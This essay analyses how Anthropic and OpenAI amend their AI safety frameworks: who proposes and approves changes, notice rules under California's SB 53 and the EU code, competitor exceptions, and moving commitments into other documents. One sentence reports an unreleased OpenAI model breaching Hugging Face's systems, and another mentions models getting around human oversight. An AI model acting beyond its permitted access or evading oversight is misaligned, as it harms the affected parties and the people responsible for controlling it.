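# How AI Developers Change Their Own Safety Policies, and Who Has the Authority to Do It

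## Safety frameworks and what it means to amend them

A safety framework is an AI developer's written plan for handling the most severe risks from its own models. The developer sets out which abilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will have in place once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. OpenAI's version is called the Preparedness Framework. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them.

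A company that writes its own safety framework can also change it. Within fairly loose legal limits, each developer decides who inside the company may make changes, whom they must consult first, and how much notice everyone else gets. These rules affect how far outsiders can rely on the framework.

The basic unit of a framework is a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability) paired with a safeguard. For example, one row of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 2026, covers existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models that cross it, Anthropic commits to maintaining its "ASL-3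 protections" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). These include classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. They also include access controls for trusted customers exempt from the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the restrictions, and a set of security controls.

An amendment can redefine the ability in such a row, shorten the list of protections, or change the verb. In this row, Anthropic commits to the protections by saying it "will maintain or improve" them. It only "expects" them to satisfy a broader standard, a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and it adds that it cannot guarantee this. Rewriting a commitment as an expectation weakens the company's obligation even if the description of the safeguard stays the same. Anthropic made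 a similar change in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 kept a demanding security standard, meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, but changed it from a requirement on Anthropic to a recommendation for the whole industry.

### Why the documents change

Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and its changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026. Many of the reasons for the changes are mundane. In 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also lengthened one interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It turned a threshold for models able to replicate and adapt on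 their own into a checkpoint, which only prompts more testing, after concluding that abilities at that level did not call for stronger safeguards.

Some amendments clarify ambiguous wording. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, defined as compressing two years of past progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the first meaning five weeks later, in version 3.1. In July 2026 it revised the threshold again, deciding that steady or slowing AI progress would not cross it, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. A company that could not make such changes would be stuck with a threshold it did not know how to apply. Still, the July revision was hardly neutral, since it resolved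 an unclear case in the way that triggers fewer obligations.

Williams and Freund go further and argue that current frameworks will not remain fit for purpose as capabilities and risks grow, so willingness to revise them is a merit. This is hard to dispute in general, but a developer that can fix a bad threshold can also drop one that is burdensome to meet. A promise matters most to its recipients when the promisor would later prefer not to keep it. If a developer can revise its framework at will in those cases, the framework is a statement of present intentions, and only the embarrassment of changing it in public discourages the developer from doing so.

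The best-known example concerns pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning and note that the earlier versions contained an escape clause. But they report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments, and they expect that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn far more scrutiny under the old wording.

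They also point out that the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have obliged the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to stop. A promise that is too demanding can therefore bias the testing on which it depends. This seems a good argument for having some way to amend a framework, but it has much less bearing on who should hold that power or whether the company should be able to use it alone.

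### The parts of an amendment rule

A safety framework's amendment clause sets out how the developer may change the framework. Under Anthropic's, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who elect directors to its board.

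That clause names a proposer, an approver and a body to consult, each with different powers. The proposer decides which changes the approver considers. If only management can propose changes, a board that wants a stricter policy has to persuade management to draft one or act outside the clause. The approver can reject a change. The consulted body can neither propose nor reject one, so the board has to hear the trustees but may go ahead over their objections. If Anthropic had written "with the consent of", the trustees could block the change.

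An amendment has an approval date, a publication date, and an effective date, from which it governs the company's decisions. The notice period is the time between publication and the effective date. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so its minimum notice period is zero days, and people outside the company get time to object only if Anthropic chooses to give it to them. The effective date also needs to be clear because a developer may test a model under one version of its framework and release it under the next, and somebody has to know which version applied to each decision.

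Finally, the published record lets outsiders work out what changed. Anthropic promises to log the differences in each new version, and it keeps the old versions online. For some versions it also posts a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every altered word. As of May 2026, it listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The changelog entry for version 2.0 takes up more than a page. The entry for version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a "comprehensive rewrite", consists of two sentences and a link to an explanation elsewhere. A redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, but without one, readers who want to check the company's account of its largest revision have to compare the two texts by hand.

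A developer can also change what its framework demands in practice while leaving the text alone. These cases are easy to mistake for amendments:

- An interpretation settles what the existing words mean in a particular case. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the job of making such judgment calls, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had replaced one of its specified tests without a policy update, although an ambiguity in the text left room to argue that it needed one.
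- An exception leaves the rule standing and releases the company from it in stated circumstances. The escape clause in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, allowed for lower safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.
- A move of content puts a requirement into another document, which may have its own and easier procedure for change. Anthropic now keeps its detailed safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap.

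Moves of this last kind have become more common as laws have begun to impose duties on developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. Anyone who wants to know whether either company has changed a commitment now has to check more than one document.

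### The legal minimum

California and the European Union both have rules on updating these frameworks. The rules cover review and disclosure and leave approval largely to the company.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies its framework duties to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, which must describe how the company approaches "revisiting and updating" it. The company must also "review and, as appropriate, update its frontier AI framework at least once per year". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified text "and a justification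 for that modification within 30 days". The statute does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. It also does not require notice before a change takes effect. The 30 days run from the modification, so a developer could apparently work under a new text for most of a month before the public sees it.

The words "comply with" give a voluntary document some legal force, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations. That force applies to the current version of the text. A developer that finds a requirement too expensive may amend it, publish its reasons and comply with the new version, and the framework provisions don't require anyone else's agreement. The developer may not leave the old text in place and ignore it, or make materially misleading statements about its compliance.

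It is also unclear which document these duties cover. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which seems broad enough to include the scaling policy too. But a company could argue that only its compliance document counts. If that argument succeeded, California law would not require the company to publish a justification for amending its better-known policy.

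The European rules come from a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more detailed than the California statute. A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Such grounds can include a serious incident or a safeguard that has become much less effective. The assessment must cover whether the measures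 suit the risks, now and over the coming year, and whether the company has departed from its own framework and why.

Signatories must give every update, large or small, a version number, a date and "a changelog, describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The requirement therefore does not depend on whether a change is material, a question the California statute leaves open. Signatories must also give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, unredacted access to the update "within five business days" of its being "confirmed". They must publish only a summarised version, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

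The Code defines a "confirmed" framework as one that has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", and those procedures are the company's own. The company therefore approves a change itself, and the AI Office learns of it afterwards. An updated framework must still be "at least state-of-the-art", so a signatory that cut its safeguards well below prevailing practice could be in breach. A company must confirm its first framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The measure on updates sets no such deadline, so a signatory could approve an amended framework on the day it releases a new model and send the text to the AI Office the following week.

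## Who may propose and approve a change

California and the European Union let each developer decide who approves changes to its safety framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made different choices. Anthropic's board has to approve every new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve a new version of the Preparedness Framework, and the board may intervene afterwards. OpenAI also has a second framework for its legal obligations, and the amendment clause in that framework does not specify who approves changes.

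### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, was apparently still current in mid-November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing on the company's policy page newer than its August risk report.

The policy is unclear about who may propose changes. Its amendment clause names "the CEO and RSO" (the Responsible Scaling Officer), which suggests that both must agree. But the first duty it lists for the officer is "as needed, proposing updates to this policy", with no mention of the chief executive. If both must agree, the chief executive can keep a stricter rule from reaching the board, whereas an officer who may propose alone can take it to the directors without the chief executive's agreement. The policy gives nobody else a way to propose changes. Staff can report violations, anonymously if they like, but that procedure covers breaches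 of the existing text, not concerns that the text itself is too weak.

The board must approve every change, however small. Version 3.4 included typo and formatting corrections, and on a literal reading the board had to approve those too. This is a little absurd, but it means nobody at Anthropic has to decide which amendments are important enough for the board. Otherwise that decision would probably fall to the people who wanted the amendment.

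Anthropic has amended its policy often, even with board approval required. Its five 2026 versions took effect between February 24 and July 8, at intervals of 27 to 43 days. The board may work quickly or seldom object, but the changelog lists only the versions that the company adopted, so it can't be used to tell which.

The clause also applies the same procedure to changes that tighten the policy and changes that loosen it. That procedure applied in version 3.2, when Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request outside reviews of its risk reports. It also applied in version 3.4, when Anthropic narrowed the group of employees who must receive those reports without redactions, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

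Anthropic settled the basic division of powers at the start. In its 2023 announcement, which *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust* reproduces on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company said that the board must approve changes "following consultations with" the Trust. The current clause says "in consultation with", which is less clear that the consultation comes before the decision. The difference would matter only in a dispute, where trustees who complained that the board had voted before consulting them would have had a stronger case under the 2023 wording.

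The same policy requires the Trust's consent for two other decisions. When Anthropic chooses outside reviewers for a risk report, it must consult the board and "obtain the approval of the LTBT", which reverses the two bodies' roles in the amendment clause. The Trust and the board must also both approve any risk report in which Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. The drafters therefore knew how to give the Trust a veto, but did not give it one over amendments. The board could even amend the policy to remove these two consent rights after only consulting the Trust. The trustees do have influence outside the clause, since they can appoint a majority of the board, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* notes.

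Besides the changelog, readers can consult a section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* on how the policy had changed since the previous report. It covers two revised capability thresholds and new rules on coverage dates, redactions and review. The policy does not list such a section among a risk report's required contents, so Anthropic seems to have added it by choice.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which holds its detailed safety goals, is easier to change. In the scaling policy, Anthropic calls the Roadmap "subject to change" and promises to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The policy requires Anthropic to share the Roadmap with the board, the Trust and all full-time employees, but it doesn't assign anyone to approve changes. Anthropic must discuss changes in its next risk report. It also keeps an archive, *Frontier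 Safety Roadmap Updates*, of goals it has completed or "meaningfully modified".

One archived goal shows how the two documents overlap. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would match or beat the participants in its bug bounty program combined. It reported reaching the goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 deadline, and took it off the Roadmap. A similar aim is still in the scaling policy's main table, among the things Anthropic will do once AI has largely automated its research. But according to a footnote, that column of the table summarizes commitments made elsewhere and adds no "separate or additional plans". If Anthropic weakened a Roadmap goal, it could therefore argue that the matching line in the policy had weakened too, without a board vote.

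### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the latest known version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Its amendment clause is three sentences in an appendix. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that oversees the framework, "reviews proposed changes" and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI then handles "according to the standard decision-making process". The clause does not restrict who may propose a change, and it does not name an approver.

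Under the standard process described earlier in the same appendix, OpenAI's "Leadership" makes all final decisions. OpenAI defines Leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. The group therefore advises on an amendment and the chief executive or designee decides, as with a decision to release a model.

OpenAI (2023) set up the group in the first version of the framework, the "Beta" of December 2023. The group has little independence from the leadership it advises. Under the 2025 text, the leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The leadership can also act without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". It's debatable whether the leadership can amend the framework this way. The clause states without qualification that the group reviews proposed changes,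 but the process it refers to allows the leadership to go ahead alone.

The board becomes involved later. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports from the leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action "where necessary".

A power to reverse a change is weaker than a power to approve it, mainly because the change stands if the directors do nothing. That is the case at OpenAI, whereas at Anthropic the old text stays in force until the board approves the new one. OpenAI's directors may also consider an amendment only after the company has released a model under the new rules, and if they reversed it they would have to decide what to do about the model. They also have to find out about the amendment. The committee's general right to visibility should help, but the clause doesn't specifically require anyone to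 tell it that the framework has changed.

OpenAI's board can order a different course of action, so it could presumably insist on a stricter framework without waiting for management to draft one. Anthropic's clause doesn't give its directors this power, though they may well have it under general company law.

The clause does not require OpenAI to give advance notice of changes or to keep a record of them. OpenAI did attach a changelog with twelve numbered items to the 2025 version.

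OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the new text does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became "Critical," the highest level. On September 1, *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating on November 5, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later, OpenAI described new practices such as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) in a blog post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), rather than in a new version of the framework.

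The 2025 clause stays in force until a new version appears, so it also governs how that version is adopted. The chief executive could approve a rewrite that gives the board a vote on future amendments, or one that removes the advisory group's role in them. Anthropic's clause is no better protected, because its board can amend it like any other part of the policy.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

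The amendment clause in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document of May 2026, is longer and more specific. The following may propose an update:

- the Safety Advisory Group
- the Head of Safety Systems
- the Head of Preparedness
- the Chief Information Security Officer
- the Chief Compliance Officer
- the General Counsel
- executive leadership

OpenAI's legal function oversees the process and decides which updates are needed to keep the document "state-of-the-art and adequate for its purpose". Material updates "will be presented" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight".

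The "Update and approval process" section of OpenAI's framework doesn't give anyone the job of approving changes. Suppose OpenAI's lawyers wanted to raise the level of hacking ability that puts a model in a higher risk tier. If the two boards had to approve the change, the old threshold would stay in force until both agreed, and the directors would share responsibility for the result. Under the actual wording, OpenAI only has to show the boards the change. It doesn't have to do so before the new threshold takes effect, or wait for an answer. OpenAI must publish a material change within 30 days of the update, but the clause sets no deadline for showing it to the boards.

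In their oversight role, directors who dislike what they see can ask questions, demand reports and use whatever powers they have under company law or the Preparedness Framework, but they would have to start that process themselves.

This is particularly odd for OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. Its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. They seem the natural people to approve the framework under which the company complies, but the clause entitles them only to a presentation.

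The published document may not name an approver because, for EU purposes, it is only a summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework, and the full text may well name one. OpenAI has five business days from the last required approval to give the EU's AI Office an update. If the full text doesn't name an approver either, it's hard to say when that period begins.

Giving the legal function this role makes some sense, because OpenAI wrote this document to meet legal duties and lawyers are likely to notice when those duties change. But whether a set of safety measures is still state-of-the-art is mostly a technical question. The lawyers must work with "relevant internal stakeholders", which doesn't guarantee the Safety Advisory Group or the Head of Preparedness a part in any particular change. Those people can propose updates, while their counterparts at Anthropic can do so only if they hold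 one of two posts. However, a proposal advances only if the legal function takes it forward.

OpenAI does not have to send either board updates that are not material, and it does not promise to log them. The clause does not specify who decides which updates are material, but presumably the legal function does, since it runs the process.

### The clauses compared

| Document | Proposer | Approver | Consulted or informed | Notice before taking effect | Record |
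|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No minimum; publication on or before the effective date | Changelog of every version |
| Anthropic: Frontier Safety Roadmap, under the policy's rules | None named | None named | Board, Trust and full-time employees receive it | None | Past Roadmaps online; changes discussed in risk reports |
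| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | None named | Chief executive or a designee, through the standard process | Safety Advisory Group recommends; board may reverse | None | None required; the 2025 version has a changelog |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Seven listed officers and bodies | None named | Two boards receive material updates | None; publication within 30 days after a material update | Changelog of material updates, with reasons |

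Documents with the weakest approval rules can be stronger than others in different areas. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic promises only to record what changed in its scaling policy, though its changelog often gives reasons too.

An easy procedure also doesn't seem to produce frequent amendments. Anthropic has issued nine versions of a policy that needs board approval. OpenAI has apparently issued two versions of a framework that the chief executive can change, in December 2023 and April 2025. Two companies are too few to prove much, and Anthropic's count is higher partly because it gives even small revisions their own version numbers. A company may also have few amendments because it rarely changes its practices, or because it can change them without amending the text.

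### Which rules govern which document

The rules for changing a promise can depend on whether the company put it in its voluntary framework or in its compliance document.

The amendment clause in Anthropic's RSP applies only to "changes to the RSP". The policy therefore doesn't require the board to approve changes to the Frontier Compliance Framework or to consult the Trust about them. The company may have other internal rules that require this.

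OpenAI writes in its compliance document that, under California's SB 53, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". If a regulator accepted that, OpenAI could amend the Preparedness Framework without publishing the reasons that the statute requires for material changes.

The two documents are not fully separate. OpenAI's compliance document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. That appendix also contains the chief executive's powers and the amendment clause. OpenAI commits to keeping the compliance document up to date with its policies and procedures under the two legal regimes. A large enough change to the Preparedness Framework could therefore require an update to the compliance document, which would trigger the disclosure duties. OpenAI provides no rule for which document prevails if the two conflict.

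OpenAI's treatment of persuasion suggests that it can change its Preparedness Framework more easily than its compliance document. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. A year later OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories in the compliance document, which it wrote partly to satisfy the EU's code. The company calls its approach to this category exploratory and has not yet defined any risk tiers for it. Even so, dropping the category again would be harder, because OpenAI would have to reconcile the change with the code.

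OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers internal models more broadly than its Frontier Governance Framework does. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal ones, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework covers AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability, and safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a similar complaint about Anthropic from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who calls its compliance framework weaker than its scaling policy and argues that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

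If he is right, both companies keep most of their commitments about internal models in their voluntary frameworks. These models can do damage before release, as when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic's board must decide on any change to those commitments, while OpenAI's chief executive can make changes that stand unless the board overrules them.

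## Ways to lower a requirement without amending the framework

Approval rules for amendments apply only when a company amends its framework. A company may be able to lower a requirement without an amendment if it wrote an exception into the framework in advance, kept the requirement in another document that is easier to change, or reserved a general right to revise its safeguards.

### Exceptions for careless competitors

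OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an exception for cases in which a rival takes fewer precautions. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", so a rival's reckless hacking model would not justify weaker protections against biological weapons. OpenAI must also meet four conditions:

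- It has "rigorously" confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival releases a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and does not screen users' requests. OpenAI has a similar model behind a filter that also blocks many legitimate biology questions, and it wants to loosen the filter. The exception doesn't say who decides, so presumably the standard process applies and the chief executive or a designee would decide. The public would learn of the decision from OpenAI's acknowledgement, which would also be the main public record because the framework and its changelog would stay the same. The framework doesn't specify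 when OpenAI must publish the acknowledgement or how detailed it must be.

The more damage the rival has already done, the easier it is for OpenAI to meet the condition on overall risk. If anyone can get the same help from the rival's model, OpenAI could argue that loosening its own filter adds little risk. The argument would be weaker if OpenAI had many more users or a better model, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

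The minimum level of protection also depends on the rival. On an imaginary scale from 0 to 10, if OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 and the rival's are at 2, OpenAI could go down to 3. OpenAI says this condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it does prevent OpenAI from going below the rival's level. However, if a single developer is careless, every company with a similar exception could still lower its safeguards to just above that developer's level. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote two critics who share this worry, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI commentator Gary Marcus. Marcus took the exception as a sign that none of the company's safety promises is "carved in stone".

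Rivals' behavior can also affect the Safety Advisory Group's assessment of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, because one factor the group considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. None of the four conditions applies to this assessment. This seems a larger gap than the exception itself, since a rival's release could lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI invoking the exception or acknowledging an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarize or redact that reasoning.

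Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a much narrower exception. According to Williams and Freund, it covered an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it. Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0, in October 2024. It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

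Anthropic could have lowered its requirement based on a forecast of what a rival would do, while OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has already acted. Anthropic did not promise to stay safer than the rival, and OpenAI did not promise to press for regulation.

Anthropic put the 2024 exception in a footnote to its amendment clause, which suggests that it meant to lower the safeguards by amending the policy in the usual way. If so, the footnote was mainly a warning about a possible future amendment. But the wording is ambiguous, and Anthropic could have argued that the footnote already allowed it to lower the safeguards without an amendment.

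### Appendix A of Anthropic's version 3

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has instead included an appendix on when competitors' conduct requires the company to do more. Two of the appendix's three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
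- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If the safeguard is a significant improvement and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

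As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with less strict safeguards and adds more if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

Under version 2 of Anthropic's framework, if the company could not tell how careful a competitor was, it had no clear basis for using the exception, so the requirement stayed in place. Under version 3, the same uncertainty keeps the stronger duty from taking effect. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. Neither of the two scenarios that can require a delay covers the case where several competitors are close behind and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't commit to it.

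If Anthropic is holding back a model while in the lead and then concludes that a competitor is catching up, its duty to delay would end without anyone amending the policy or invoking an exception. The appendix does not specify who reaches that conclusion or require an announcement.

Outsiders might find out from a later risk report. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other companies' models, it must explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. This second requirement partly preserves the promise in the old footnote.

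### Whether an exception is more honest than a broken promise

The main defense of these clauses is that stating an exception in advance is more candid than breaching a promise later. Customers, employees and regulators then know beforehand when they should not rely on the promise. If a company makes an absolute promise that it would abandon under pressure, they learn this only when the company abandons it.

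An exception can also restrain a company more than its amendment rule does. To use its exception, OpenAI must confirm certain facts about a rival and keep its own protections above the rival's. Its chief executive could approve an amendment lowering the same safeguard without meeting either condition, so the conditions would bind OpenAI only if it chose the exception over an amendment. It might do so because a developer that relied on a written exception could argue under California's SB 53 that it had complied with its framework and had not modified it.

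A developer is more candid about an exception when it puts the exception where readers will notice it. Anthropic stated its pause commitment at the start of version 2.0 but put the exception in footnote 18, on page 12. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. OpenAI gave its exception a numbered section and described all the conditions in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI did better by this measure, though the exception's prominence probably helped attract the criticism.

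Williams and Freund defend dropping the pause commitment openly because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But they count the escape clause among the worse options. They worry that a company relying on such a clause has an incentive to argue that it is adding little risk, even when it is adding a lot. OpenAI's condition on overall risk creates the same incentive.

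### Moving a commitment to another document

A company usually has to amend its framework once to move a commitment into another document. After that, it can weaken the commitment under the rules for changing that document.

When OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it left the risk to three other measures: the Model Spec (its published guidelines for how its models should behave), its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before releasing them. The ban binds OpenAI's customers rather than OpenAI, and the investigations catch violations only once a model is in use.

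Outsiders disagreed about whether this was reasonable. An AI safety researcher at another organization told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous risk than help with weapons or cyberattacks. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. The researcher makes a good case against a strict pre-release test, but OpenAI could have dropped the test and still kept persuasion in the framework. In the same update, it created "Research Categories" for risks that did not meet its criteria for full tracking, and put nuclear and radiological risks there. The Safety Advisory Group still receives reviews of those risks and considers whether to recommend changes to the framework, but it has no duty to do this for persuasion.

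If OpenAI later wanted to relax its ban on political campaigning, the framework would not require the group to review the change, because the amendment clause covers only changes to the framework itself. The framework also does not specify who would decide. Outsiders would have to notice the new wording in the Model Spec and compare it with the old. Even in April 2025 this took some care, because the framework linked to two editions of the Model Spec, from February 2025 and May 2024.

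Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company says are "not hard commitments". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suspects that Anthropic keeps them out of the scaling policy because it updates them so often. Neither the policy nor the Roadmap names anyone who must approve a change to these goals, but Anthropic keeps a detailed log. Anthropic (2026) lists twelve updates between April 2 and October 19. One corrected a typo in a date. Another, made ten days before the deadline, postponed the first phase of an experimental security project from May 15 to September 30. Anthropic said it had put the resources into broader security improvements, which it expected to make more difference to safety.

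The clearest case of a weakened goal concerns Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and behavior Anthropic wants from its models. Anthropic's goal for October 1, 2026, was to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution and to thoroughly test its arguments that its models are aligned. It retired the goal on October 19. By then it had stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended.

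Anthropic kept a promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days, but the company had already changed when that period begins. Since July, the 90 days have started when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text, rather than when it makes a relevant internal update. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can give the company more time.

The log does not record who decided to retire the goal, but the decision is public, and the next risk report must cover it. Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals* (2026), preserves the goal's February and July wordings, its target date and how confident Anthropic was of reaching it. This is a much better public record than the changelog entry for version 3.0 of the scaling policy. Moving goals into the Roadmap therefore removed the need for board approval without hiding the changes.

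It also lets readers check Anthropic's promise to strive not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. Anthropic has a fair reason for ending the data checks, since a recent repeat of them also found nothing. It gives no reason for falling short on the testing.

### Reserving the right to change

A developer could also write that it may update its framework at any time. Neither Anthropic's scaling policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a sentence that blunt. A developer whose framework did could promise outside testing before each release, then delete the promise on the morning of a launch. Anyone with authority over the web page might be able to make that decision. Unless a law required more, outsiders would learn of the change only if they checked the page, and the best record of the earlier version might be a copy that somebody happened to save.

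In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Anthropic spokesperson rejected this description of the company's policy and pointed to its "defined process" for updates. The article concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define warning-sign tests for the next safety level before training models at ASL-3. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it was dropping a commitment of this kind because it added unnecessary complexity. The spokesperson was right that the policy says who must approve a change, but the policy does not restrict when they may approve it or require advance notice.

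Both companies reserve more limited rights to change particular safeguards. OpenAI lists possible protections against misuse in an appendix, including identity checks, monitoring and human review, but says the list is not a definitive checklist for any launch. It could drop identity checks without an amendment if it judged the remaining safeguards sufficient. Anthropic says the specifics of its protections against existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons may change, but promises that any replacements will be at least as robust.

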